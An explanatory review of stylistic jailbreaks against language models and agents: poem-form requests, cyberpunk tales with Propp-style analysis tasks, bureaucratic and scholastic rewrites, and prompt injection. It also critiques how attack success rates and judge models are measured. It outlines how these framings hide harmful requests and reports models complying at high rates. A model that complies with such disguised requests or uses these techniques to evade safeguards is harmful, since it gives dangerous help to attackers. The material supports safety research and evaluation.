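# Poem-form, stylised and multi-turn prompt attacks on AI agents

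## Agents, refusals and how attacks are counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons or defrauding people, and users have looked for ways around those refusals. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

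A stylistic attack is a jailbreak that keeps the harmful goal and changes only the form of the request. A request the model would refuse in plain prose might be rewritten as a story, a block of code or, in a poem-form attack, verse. A multi-turn attack spreads the goal over several messages, with later messages building on the model's earlier replies. Against a chatbot, either attack can at worst produce harmful text. But the same models now also work as agents, which use tools over several steps to send mail, run code or make payments, so a successful jailbreak can lead an agent to carry out the harmful act itself.

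### How a model learns to refuse

Models learn most of their refusal behaviour late in training. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters prefer a polite refusal to bomb-making instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Developers also write or collect jailbreaks and train the model to handle them, which is called adversarial training.

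According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, adversarial training works, but developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers keep finding new failures, and one crowd-sourcing effort that the review cites gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Refusal training uses examples to teach a model a tendency to refuse, not a rule that blocks requests by topic. Researchers have to test whether that tendency carries over to requests that look unlike the examples, and it does not always. Some have found that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in the training data.

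Because of this, many companies put separate filters around the model. A filter is typically another, often smaller, model whose only job is to check the user's message or the main model's answer and block or flag what looks harmful. A message that gets the main model to comply must still pass the filter, and an output filter can catch a harmful answer even if the question seemed innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computing and that some attacks get past them.

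### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a Friday train to Leeds and put it in a calendar. The model reads the request and a list of the tools it may use. It plans, often in ordinary sentences, and then writes a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, a timetable search) and fills in the details. The model cannot run the search itself, so conventional software around it does this and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then either writes another call, this time to the calendar, or tells the user that the job is done.

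An agent can refuse at each pass through its loop, and it can fail to do so at any of them. It also reads much that its user didn't write, such as web pages, e-mails and files, and this text enters the same stream as the user's instructions.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

That stream lets people other than the user attack the agent. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a line on a web page telling any visiting agent to forward its user's mail. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the harm usually falls on others.

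Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "direct" from "indirect" prompt injection, and Swaney (2024) explains that the direct kind is text the user enters. In the vocabulary above, "prompt injection" covers only the indirect kind, and much of what NIST calls direct prompt injection would count as a jailbreak.

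Poems, literary framings, unusual formatting and gradual persuasion over many messages are mainly jailbreak techniques. For example, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, assumed an attacker who could only send the model one text prompt. Agents with tools face both jailbreaks by users, who can talk them into harmful tasks, and attacks by strangers, who can plant such tasks in documents.

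### The attack success rate

Nearly every study of these attacks reports its result as an attack success rate. In the version that Bisconti and colleagues used, the formula is

attack success rate = unsafe outputs ÷ all outputs

If 43 of a model's 100 answers are unsafe, the attack success rate is 43%. This figure means little without a baseline, which is the rate for the same requests written in plain prose and sent in a single message. The difference between the two rates is the effect of changing the form.

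The result of this formula depends on which requests the researchers send, who judges the answers, how many tries each request gets, and which safeguards are switched on. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives a similar list of what jailbreak success depends on: the threat model (who the attacker is and what the attacker can do), the attempt budget, the evaluator and the defence setting.

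Some requests that studies label harmful are not very harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 prompts written for an earlier study to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. In the earlier study, models had answered between 31% and 52% of the full set without a jailbreak. A model that answers the milder requests may be behaving properly, but each answer still raises its measured attack success rate.

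The judge can matter even more. Early studies searched each answer for stock phrases of refusal and counted it as a success if they found none. That is cheap and repeatable, but an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless. Most recent work relies on judge models, language models that label answers as safe or unsafe. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured what the switch does. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests throughout, and scored the results in three ways: by a keyword search, by a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences, and by a larger Qwen3 model that followed a written rubric. The rubric gives a refusal zero and grades every other answer on how specific and how convincing it is. Three of the eight attacks show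 how far the scores can diverge:

| Attack | Keyword search | Trained classifier | Judge model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranks first when successes are counted by keyword search and last when they are counted by a judge model. The researchers checked 50 of the Vicuna answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The science-fiction row is more relevant to stylistic attacks. The classifier found no successes in that row while the judge model found many, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest sensitivity to narrative text as one possible reason. They had no human labels to show which was right. The attacks also had different numbers of tries, so the table is better evidence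 about judges than about which attack is strongest.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published judging methods on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. On the first set, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The team that built JADES also built that set, which might have favoured it, but JADES came first on the second set too. A simpler method, which asks a model for one overall verdict, did worse. On the second set, which contains no outright refusals, it agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the answers it marked as successful were failures by those labels.

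Errors of this size do the most damage at the low end of the scale. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

expected measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

A judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 6% of failed ones will report a success rate of about 56% if the true rate is 60%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 2%, it will report nearly 8%, and most of the attacks it counts as successes will have failed. Published rates are therefore least reliable for the safest models, and they can be too low as well as too high, because a judge can also miss successful attacks. The same judge can also make different kinds of mistake on different models. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge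 is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because its mistakes differ between them.

Bisconti and colleagues tried to limit such errors with a panel of three open-weight judge models. Each judge labelled every answer, and an answer counted as unsafe when at least two labelled it unsafe. The researchers checked the panel against 2,100 human labels on 600 answers and report strong agreement. But all three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and language models are known to favour their own output. The rubric was also broad. It counted any "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, even if the answer contained nothing a criminal could use.

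The number of tries allowed per request changes what an attack success rate measures. Studies that allow several tries usually count a request as broken if any one of them works, so more tries can only raise the rate. A rate based on the best of fifty tries is therefore not directly comparable with a rate based on one.

Researchers can test a bare model, a model as its developer serves it to other companies' software, or a finished product with added filters and account monitoring. An attack that works on the bare model may fail on the finished product. Bisconti and colleagues used each provider's default settings. They did not test hardened settings, further filters or the software that turns a model into an agent, and they note that these layers might weaken or strengthen the effect.

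### How much 20 prompts can tell

Even with all four choices fixed, chance can strongly affect the result of a small test. In the 2025 poetry study, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 2 of the 20 hand-written poems, a rate of 10%, but with so few poems the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The textbook shortcut takes 10% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and gives a range from −3% to 23%, and a negative failure rate is impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard correction for small samples, avoids this. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs on either side of a centre:

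centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For p = 0.10 and n = 20, the centre is 0.164 and the half-width is 0.137, so the interval runs from about 3% to 30%. The interval for a model with no failures in 20 prompts still reaches 16%. Twenty prompts are therefore too few to say with confidence which of the two models is safer. With 1,200 prompts, the same 10% rate would give an interval of roughly 8% to 12%.

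Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the prompts as random draws from a larger population, which hand-picked poems are not, and assumes that the judge never errs. Many researchers skip it. Bean and colleagues, whose review Ulurmak and Kurban cite, looked at 445 articles on language model benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

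### The AILuminate prompts

Several studies of stylistic attacks start from the same stock of plain-prose requests, so it helps to know what is in it. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics that sets standard tests for AI. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe two sets of 12,000 English prompts, one for practice and one that MLCommons keeps secret for official grading. Each has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories:

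- violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy;
- sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral).

The categories differ greatly in severity. Under MLCommons' standard, financial advice without a disclaimer and help with a nerve agent are both violations, so we can learn little about the most serious requests from an average over all 12 categories. The standard also makes an allowance for fiction, so a character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, although the chatbot may not urge its user to. Graders of answers to literary prompts have to decide where that allowance ends.

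MLCommons has published 1,200 prompts, a tenth of the AILuminate practice set. Bisconti and colleagues used 1,200 AILuminate prompts, 100 per category, as their prose baseline and had a model turn them into verse. Half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and half imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse, such as claiming to be a researcher. None imitate an expert attacker who adjusts each attempt to the last reply, and every prompt is a single message.

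## Harmful requests written as poems

The best-known test of poem-form prompts comes from Icaro Lab, an Italian group of researchers from the firm DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome. In November 2025, Bisconti and colleagues at the lab reported that 25 models from nine providers gave unsafe answers to 62% of a small set of hand-written poems. They also tested the models on 1,200 requests from AILuminate, where the attack success rate was 8% in prose and 43% in verse. The AILuminate comparison is the stronger evidence, because the hand-written poems have no prose baseline.

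Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, explained where the idea came from in *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), an article by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. An older attack adds an adversarial suffix to a request. This is a string of odd-looking text, calculated by a computer, that can bypass a model's safety training. Developers now test for such strings regularly. Pierucci and his colleagues wondered whether poetry, which also combines words in unexpected ways, could have the same effect without the mathematics.

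### How the researchers made the poems

The researchers wrote 20 poems themselves, in English and Italian. Each contains a request from one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; the manipulation of people; and loss of control, which covers AI systems that copy or change themselves without permission. Each poem has a few lines of scene-setting followed by one explicit instruction.

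The lab withheld the poems and published a harmless example about a baker instead. It opens with a secret oven and how one learns to use it, and it ends: "Describe the method, line by measured line, that shapes a cake whose layers intertwine." In a real attack, the metaphor would disguise the subject, but the request for a method would be just as plain.

For the larger test, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, turn the 1,200 AILuminate prompts into verse. They gave it five of their own poems as style examples. They say they told it to preserve each request and not to make it more harmful. They discarded the under 1% of results that no longer fit the original prompt's hazard category.

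Each of the 25 models then received every prompt once in prose and once in verse, producing about 60,000 answers. The models had no tools and received no follow-up messages, so these rates may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### What the models did

Results on the 20 hand-written poems varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and GPT-5 nano gave none. Twelve models failed on more than 70% of the poems, while four, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, failed on 10% or fewer.

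Some poems also worked much better than others. The two most successful, about code injection and password cracking, drew unsafe answers from 21 of the 25 models. The least successful, about psychological abuse, drew them from six. Our averages of the published success rates by area are 78% for cyber-attack poems, 68% for loss of control, 53% for CBRN and 44% for manipulation. Each area has only three to seven poems, so one unusual poem can change its average a lot.

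On the AILuminate prompts, the differences between providers were just as large:

| Provider | Unsafe in prose | Unsafe in verse | Rise in points | Verse ÷ prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 62 | 7.3 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 57 | 7.4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% | 56 | 9.8 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 49 | 3.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 46 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 38 | 5.6 |
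| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 7 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3 | 2.5 |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 35 | 5.3 |

A low rate of answering harmful requests in prose did not reliably predict a low rate for poems. Qwen's models answered fewer of the prose requests than Meta's did, but far more of the poems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did well on both, so the weakness is not inevitable in language models. Something in those companies' training or safeguards held up better, but the study cannot show what.

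The rates rose in all 12 hazard categories. The rise was largest for privacy requests, from 8% to 53%, and smallest for sexual content, from 12% to 37%. The rate for indiscriminate weapons rose from 7% to 45%, so the overall rise does not come only from AILuminate's milder requests.

In an earlier test by MLCommons, its own collection of jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers to AILuminate prompts from 20% to 40%. Verse produced a larger rise, from a prose baseline of 8%, and Bisconti and colleagues conclude that it disrupts models more than those jailbreaks do. However, they acknowledge that MLCommons used a different system to judge the answers. Their prose baseline was also less than half of MLCommons's, so the comparison shows at most that verse is about as effective as known jailbreaks.

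### Checking the claims against the tables

News coverage often repeated the claim that verse makes attacks up to 18 times as successful. That figure fits one model, Qwen3-Max, whose attack success rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. Across all 25 models, verse made attacks about 5 times as successful.

Ratios are also a poor way to compare models, because even a small rise from a very low rate in prose produces a large ratio. The rate of unsafe answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose elevenfold, but only from 0.8% to 8.9%. Mistral's Magistral Medium had the highest rate in verse, 77%, but its ratio is only 3.4 because it had already answered 23% of the prose prompts unsafely.

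"Widespread" would describe the poetry jailbreak more fairly than "universal", the word in the study's title. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on verse than on prose, giving unsafe answers to 0.6% of the poems (about 7) and 2.3% of the plain requests (about 27), a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. GPT-5 nano went from about 10 unsafe answers on prose to 18 on verse, which could easily be chance. The other 23 models all did worse on verse, by between 1.6 and 68 percentage points.

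Several statements in the text of the study also disagree with its own figures:

| Statement in the text | Figures in the tables or methods |
|---|---|
| Claude models failed on 45–55% of the hand-written poems | 10%, 35% and 45% |
| Gemini models failed on 90–100% of them | 75%, 90% and 100% |
| 13 models failed on more than 70% of them | 12 models |
| Five models failed on fewer than 35% of them | Four models |
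| There were eight CBRN poems and three on loss of control | Seven and four |
| People checked 5% of all answers | 600 of about 60,000, or 1% |
| By provider, verse raised success rates up to threefold | Up to nearly tenfold |
| MLCommons' jailbreaks raised its rate from about 10% to 20% | From 20% to 40% |
| Verse can cut refusal rates by an order of magnitude | Safe answers fell from 92% to 57% on average, and from 91% to 23% for the model with the largest rise |

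Some of these errors exaggerate the effect and others understate it. The 55% for Claude looks like a misreading, since 55% is the share of poems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled safely. None of the errors changes the overall rates of 8% and 43%, but they are a good reason to quote the study's tables rather than its prose.

### Did the verse cause the failures?

Bisconti and colleagues publish no results for prose versions of the 20 hand-written poems. Some models may have answered some of the requests in prose too, so we cannot attribute the whole 62% to poetry.

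It is also unclear how the researchers chose the poems. The researchers label them the "Top 20" in their results table, which could mean they picked the most successful poems from a larger set. If so, 62% would be too high for a typical poem. But Pierucci described them to DW as the first 20 prompts the team turned into poems.

A later study from the same lab, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial comparison. It tested one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on 20 pairs of poems and prose requests from the same four areas, and people labelled the answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 7 of the 20 poems and 6 of the 20 prose versions, which is almost no difference. The researchers do not say whether these were the original 20 poems. The sample is also too small to rule out either a large effect or no effect. By the Wilson formula,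 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 18% to 57%, and 6 out of 20 with 15% to 52%.

Sorokoletova and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10% of the AILuminate prompts in prose and 47% in machine-written verse. The models in the original study behaved much like this, which is good evidence that the large gap was not a one-off.

It is less clear that the gap comes from form alone. In the follow-up, the instruction to the rewriting model influenced what the poems requested as well as their form. If a poem asks for more practical help than the prose prompt did, the two are no longer the same request. The original study used the same rewriting model and benchmark. It reports forbidding any strengthening of the harmful content and checking that each poem stayed in its hazard category, but a poem can stay in its category and still ask for more than the prose prompt did.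 A better check would be to have people judge whether each poem asks for the same thing as its source.

DeepSeek-R1 both wrote the verse and was one of the judges. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, Queiroz (2025) objects that using language models both to produce the test material and to judge the results risks circularity.

The objection is fair, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the main result. If verse had no effect and the true rate was 8% in both forms, the panel could have reported 43% only by wrongly flagging more than a third of the safe answers to poems and almost none of the safe answers to prose. Human labellers would probably have noticed that, even in a sample of 600. Judging errors could more easily explain smaller effects. The rate for Anthropic's models rose by only three points, and a judge slightly more likely to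 wrongly flag answers to poems could produce a rise of that size.

Bisconti and colleagues argue that their rates are probably a lower bound because they labelled answers conservatively. But they also note that judge models tend to mark too many answers as unsafe, which would inflate the rates. The broad rubric also inflates them. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than reported.

### Are people better at this than machines?

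The hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time and the machine-written ones 43%. Pierucci told DW that people are apparently still better at writing poetry, even though nobody on the team was a specialist writer and "maybe we were terrible poets". But the two sets contain different requests, so the difference could come from the subject matter as much as from the writing.

The difference is especially large for some of the safer models. Claude Opus 4.1 failed on 35% of the hand-written poems and 5% of the machine-written ones, while gpt-oss-120b failed on 50% and 9%. Even with only 20 hand-written poems, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the interval around Claude Opus 4.1's 35% starts at 18%. Either the researchers wrote more effective attacks than DeepSeek-R1 did, or these models were already weaker on the requests in the small set. The lab could have tested which explanation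 was right by having DeepSeek-R1 turn the same 20 requests into poems. If the human writing made the difference, automated tests understate the risk for the models that seem to handle verse well.

### Did smaller models refuse more often?

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refused the poems more often than larger models from the same company. In their main example, the GPT-5 family, GPT-5 nano failed on none of the 20 hand-written poems, GPT-5 mini on one and the full GPT-5 on two. A difference of one poem means little, but the order was the same for the machine-written poems, with failure rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of the three in prose, so the models' general caution alone does not explain the order in verse.

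The researchers add that the Claude and Grok families show similar trends, but their tables only partly support this. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, did refuse most often. However, Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic's largest line, refused more often than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lighter Grok 4 Fast failed more often than Grok 4 on both sets of poems.

We can extend the comparison to the eight families in which the study tested both a smaller and a larger model. Some companies don't publish their models' sizes, so we ordered some pairs by their place in the company's product line.

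| Smaller / larger model | Hand-written poems | Machine-written verse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano / GPT-5 | 0% / 10% | 1.5% / 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Opus 4.1 | 10% / 35% | 0.6% / 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite / Pro | 75% / 100% | 64.8% / 66.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 / Large | 80% / 85% | 65.5% / 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-Max | 70% / 90% | 69.1% / 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout / Maverick | 70% / 70% | 49.6% / 43.4% |
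| gpt-oss-20b / gpt-oss-120b | 65% / 50% | 23.3% / 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast / Grok 4 | 45% / 35% | 35.6% / 34.4% |

On the hand-written poems, the smaller model did better in five families, worse in two and equally well in one. On the machine-written verse, which is the more reliable test, it did better in four and worse in four. The clearest counter-example is gpt-oss, where the smaller model failed more than twice as often in verse. The comparison is clear because OpenAI built the models as one family and publishes their sizes.

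The researchers suggest two explanations for this pattern and call for further tests of both. A small model may fail to comply because it doesn't understand a metaphor well enough to find the harmful request inside it. It may also be more inclined to refuse when a message looks strange or ambiguous.

These explanations predict different answers. Given a harmful version of the baker poem, a model that missed the metaphor would talk about cakes, while a cautious model would decline. The study scores both answers as safe, so we can't tell from its published rates which happened. Reading a sample of the safe answers would help. Neither explanation accounts for gpt-oss-20b, which did worse than the larger gpt-oss model in both prose and verse.

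The pattern also failed to appear when the lab hid requests in short stories instead of poems. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) tested the same 25 models and one more, and found no substantial effect of model size. Together, these results give us little reason to expect that being small makes a model safer against stylistic attacks.

### Portuguese, and the lack of replications

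The study provides little evidence about languages other than English. All the machine-written verse was in English. Some of the 20 hand-written poems were in Italian, but the published results do not separate them from the English ones.

Queiroz, of the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil, argues that researchers should test Portuguese next. His paper criticises the Icaro Lab study and outlines a possible Portuguese test, but contains no new measurements. He suggests that models may have seen fewer safety examples in Portuguese during training, and that the language's flexible word order and rich traditions of sung and improvised verse might take a request even further from ordinary prose. Either could make the attack stronger, but he presents both as open questions.

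His proposed test would systematically vary the length of the lines, from seven syllables to twelve, and the position of the stresses. Readers can count the syllables of a Portuguese line in more than one way, depending on whether they run neighbouring vowels together, so the same line may have nine or ten syllables. Researchers would have to agree on a way of counting before they could compare metres.

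This proposal responds to Queiroz's most useful criticism, that the Icaro Lab team measured the effect of "poetry" as a whole. Their poems combine metaphor, rhythm, unusual vocabulary and line breaks, and the 2025 results cannot show which of these matters. Pierucci likewise told DW that the team did not yet know whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor made the attacks succeed. Queiroz also suspects that experimental prose in the manner of James Joyce or Gertrude Stein could be a stronger attack than verse, since nothing on the page would mark it as unusual in form. He offers no test of this idea. The study's tables give detailed results by model and by type of risk, contrary to his complaint that it gives neither.

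He also noted in 2025 that no independent team had replicated the study, and that still appears to be true in October 2026. The follow-up on Qwen3-14B came from the same lab and used the same rewriting method. Outsiders can't exactly repeat the part that used hand-written poems, because those poems are secret. But the 1,200 AILuminate prompts are public, so another team could turn them into its own verse, use different judges and see whether the gap remains.

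There also seems to be no published test of verse on models released in 2026. The 25 models in the original study date from 2024 and 2025. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), also from Icaro Lab, covered newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it used five other literary and scholarly styles and no poems.

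## Tales, scholarly commentary and other literary styles

Literary forms other than verse also weaken refusals. In 2026, Icaro Lab reported similar failures when it hid requests in short stories, mock theology, office jargon and rambling memoirs, and a team in Shenzhen reported them with fan fiction. In most of these tests, the researchers changed the model's task as well as the wording, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the style.

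### A new style or a new task

A person who changes only the style of a request asks for the same thing in different words. *Say It Differently* (2025), for instance, reworded harmful requests to sound polite, frightened or curious, while trying to keep the meaning the same. Icaro Lab's hand-written poems also disguised the subject, but they still contained a direct request for a method.

A person can change the task by writing a folk tale in which an old gardener teaches the hero to save the village's last apple tree by pruning it, and then asking the model for an essay on what the hero learned. The person never asks how to prune a tree, but a thorough essay will explain it. If the gardener's advice were about explosives, an equally thorough essay would contain something harmful.

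### Adversarial Tales

Bisconti and colleagues tested this approach in their January 2026 paper on "adversarial tales". They wrote 40 short stories in the style of cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about hackers and powerful corporations. Each story contains harmful technical information and ends with a request to analyse the plot.

The analysis follows Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who broke Russian folk tales into 31 recurring steps, which he called functions. For example, the hero lacks something, receives guidance or obtains a magical object. A wizard may give the guidance in one tale and an animal in another, but the function stays the same. To describe the guidance in one of Icaro Lab's stories, a model has to describe whatever the researchers used as guidance.

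The researchers sent the stories as single messages to the 25 models from the poetry study and to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 71.3% of the time. Rates ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout. Twenty of the 26 models gave unsafe answers to more than half the stories.

Some models that had resisted the hand-written poems did much worse on the tales. GPT-5 nano had failed on none of the 20 poems but failed on 38% of the stories, and the full GPT-5 went from 10% to 43%. The ranking of the four risk areas changed too:

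| Risk area | Hand-written poems | Hand-written tales |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 44% | 95% |
| Cyber-attacks | 78% | 90% |
| CBRN weapons | 53% | 52% |
| Loss of control | 68% | 46% |

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that models resisted the CBRN stories better because developers train them harder on that subject and because manipulation fits more naturally into a story than chemistry does. The first explanation doesn't account for the loss-of-control stories, which failed even more often. We also can't tell how much of the change comes from the form, because the poems and tales contain different requests.

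The researchers predicted that their stories would succeed more often than the same requests in direct prose or ordinary fiction, but they report no results for either. The 71.3% success rate therefore shows that these prompts often work, but not how much the literary analysis contributes.

The stories also contain some of the harmful information that the attack is meant to elicit. An answer that only repeats this information gives an attacker nothing new, but it can still count as unsafe. The study does not measure how much the models added, so its success rate better indicates how often they failed to detect a harmful task than how much they would help a criminal.

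The paper probably mislabels its results by provider. It describes them as covering only the ten most successful prompts, which would make them much higher than the rates for a typical story, but averaging the individual models' rates on all 40 stories gives nearly the same figures. For Claude Opus 4.1, the paper lists 43% of answers as safe and 47% as unsafe, without explaining the other 10%.

When models did refuse, they usually turned down the analysis in general terms or gave a very short answer, and rarely pointed out the harmful content. Bisconti and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were cautious about an odd request and had not recognised the attack. If so, the same models might refuse harmless literary analysis. Sending them harmless stories with the same instructions would test this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

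### Five styles in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

The lab's next study, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark of April 2026, does have a plain-prose baseline. Galisai and colleagues started from AILuminate requests and had DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite them in five styles, each with its own task:

- **Tales:** a cyberpunk story, which the model must analyse in Propp's terms.
- **Semiosphere:** dense bureaucratic language, which the model must translate into something clearer.
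- **Hermeneutics** (the theory of interpretation): a text with its meaning scattered in fragments, which the model must piece together.
- **Scholasticism** (the method of medieval universities): a debate in archaic theological language, which the model must settle.
- **Stream of consciousness:** a disordered memoir, which the model must psychoanalyse to work out what the writer will do next.

The 31 models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original requests. When the requests were rewritten in five styles, the rate ranged from 36.8% for stream of consciousness to about 65% for scholasticism. The paper gives the combined rate for all five styles as 55.14% in one place and 55.75% in another, both about 14 times the rate for the original requests.

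The results again varied widely between providers. In this table, the averages are simple means of the published rates for each provider's models:

| Provider | Average on rewritten requests | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.2%; Claude Haiku 4.5, 25.5% |
| MiniMax | 29% | One model |
| OpenAI | 42% | GPT-5.4 Mini, 22.5%; gpt-oss-20b, 59.5% |
| Qwen | 42% | Qwen 3.5 27B, 29.3%; Qwen 3 Max Thinking, 63.8% |
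| Meta | 63% | Llama 4 Scout, 61.5%; Llama 4 Maverick, 63.6% |
| xAI | 66% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 54.2%; Grok 4.20, 77.2% |
| ByteDance | 67% | Seed 2.0 Lite, 62.5%; Seed 2.0 Mini, 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 73% | Mistral Small, 65.2%; Mistral Large, 79.8% |
| DeepSeek | 74% | DeepSeek R1, 72.6%; DeepSeek V3.2, 74.5% |
| Z.ai | 74% | GLM 5.1, 72.3%; GLM 5 Turbo, 75.3% |
| Moonshot AI | 74% | One model |
| Google | 75% | Gemma 4 31B, 68.4%; Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 81.0% |

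A provider's average depends heavily on which of its models the researchers chose. OpenAI's 42% average combines GPT-5.4 (30.2%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (22.5%) with two older open-weight models that failed on more than half the prompts.

As with verse, results on the plain requests did little to predict these differences. Anthropic's rate rose by 14 points to 16.73%, which implies a baseline of about 3%, while Moonshot AI's rose by 72.5 points to 74.1%, from a baseline of about 2%.

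The averages also don't show which kinds of harm the models helped with. Claude Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 31% of the rewritten requests about elections and 35% of those about finance, but to none about indiscriminate weapons. DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 91% of the weapons requests. The benchmark has four separate categories for specialised advice, so these requests, which are often milder, make up about a quarter of the average.

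The samples behind such figures are small. Galisai and colleagues report that the benchmark has 7,047 items, but judging by the published percentages, each model appears to have answered only about 45 rewritten prompts in each of 15 categories, or roughly 700 in all. By the Wilson formula, zero failures in 45 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%.

### Weighing the benchmark

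Galisai and colleagues also sort their results into risk categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They report a rate of 56% for "cyber offence", but the prompts in that category are AILuminate's requests about intellectual property and privacy, so the figure is weak evidence about hacking. The "harmful manipulation" category includes prompts about violent crime and child sexual exploitation.

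The researchers conclude that probably no provider meets the EU's robustness standards, but this grouping is too loose to support a conclusion about legal compliance. DexAI, the lab's commercial partner, is an AI safety evaluation business, as MLex notes, so it has a financial interest in showing that existing tests fall short.

Three judge models labelled the answers without the requests, under instructions to label anything doubtful as unsafe. This rule probably had little effect on the baseline, since a short refusal leaves little room for doubt. It may have inflated the rates for rewritten requests, because a long commentary on an invented theological dispute is much more open to doubt.

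The plan for human review would have caught few of these errors. Human reviewers were supposed to settle cases where no two judges agreed, but three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority. Reviewers were also supposed to check answers flagged as uncertain, but the judges' response format had no way to flag them. Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 55%, but the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. PC Gamer's *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build*, an April 2026 article that includes interviews with the researchers, adds that nobody knows how accurate or usable the unsafe answers were.

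The baseline may also be too low. Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, told PC Gamer that developers train models on public test sets. If some models had been trained on the AILuminate prompts paired with suitable refusals, they would refuse the originals more readily than new requests of the same kind. Part of the gap would then be due to familiarity with the test. Testing the models on new, plainly worded requests would show how much.

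Galisai and colleagues argue that the results matter more for agents. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test it, because every attack in the benchmark was a single text message to a model without tools.

### How much does the added task matter?

Every rewritten prompt in the benchmark combines a new style with a new task, so its results cannot separate the two. Comparing it with the lab's earlier work gives some indirect evidence. Five models appear under the same names in all three studies:

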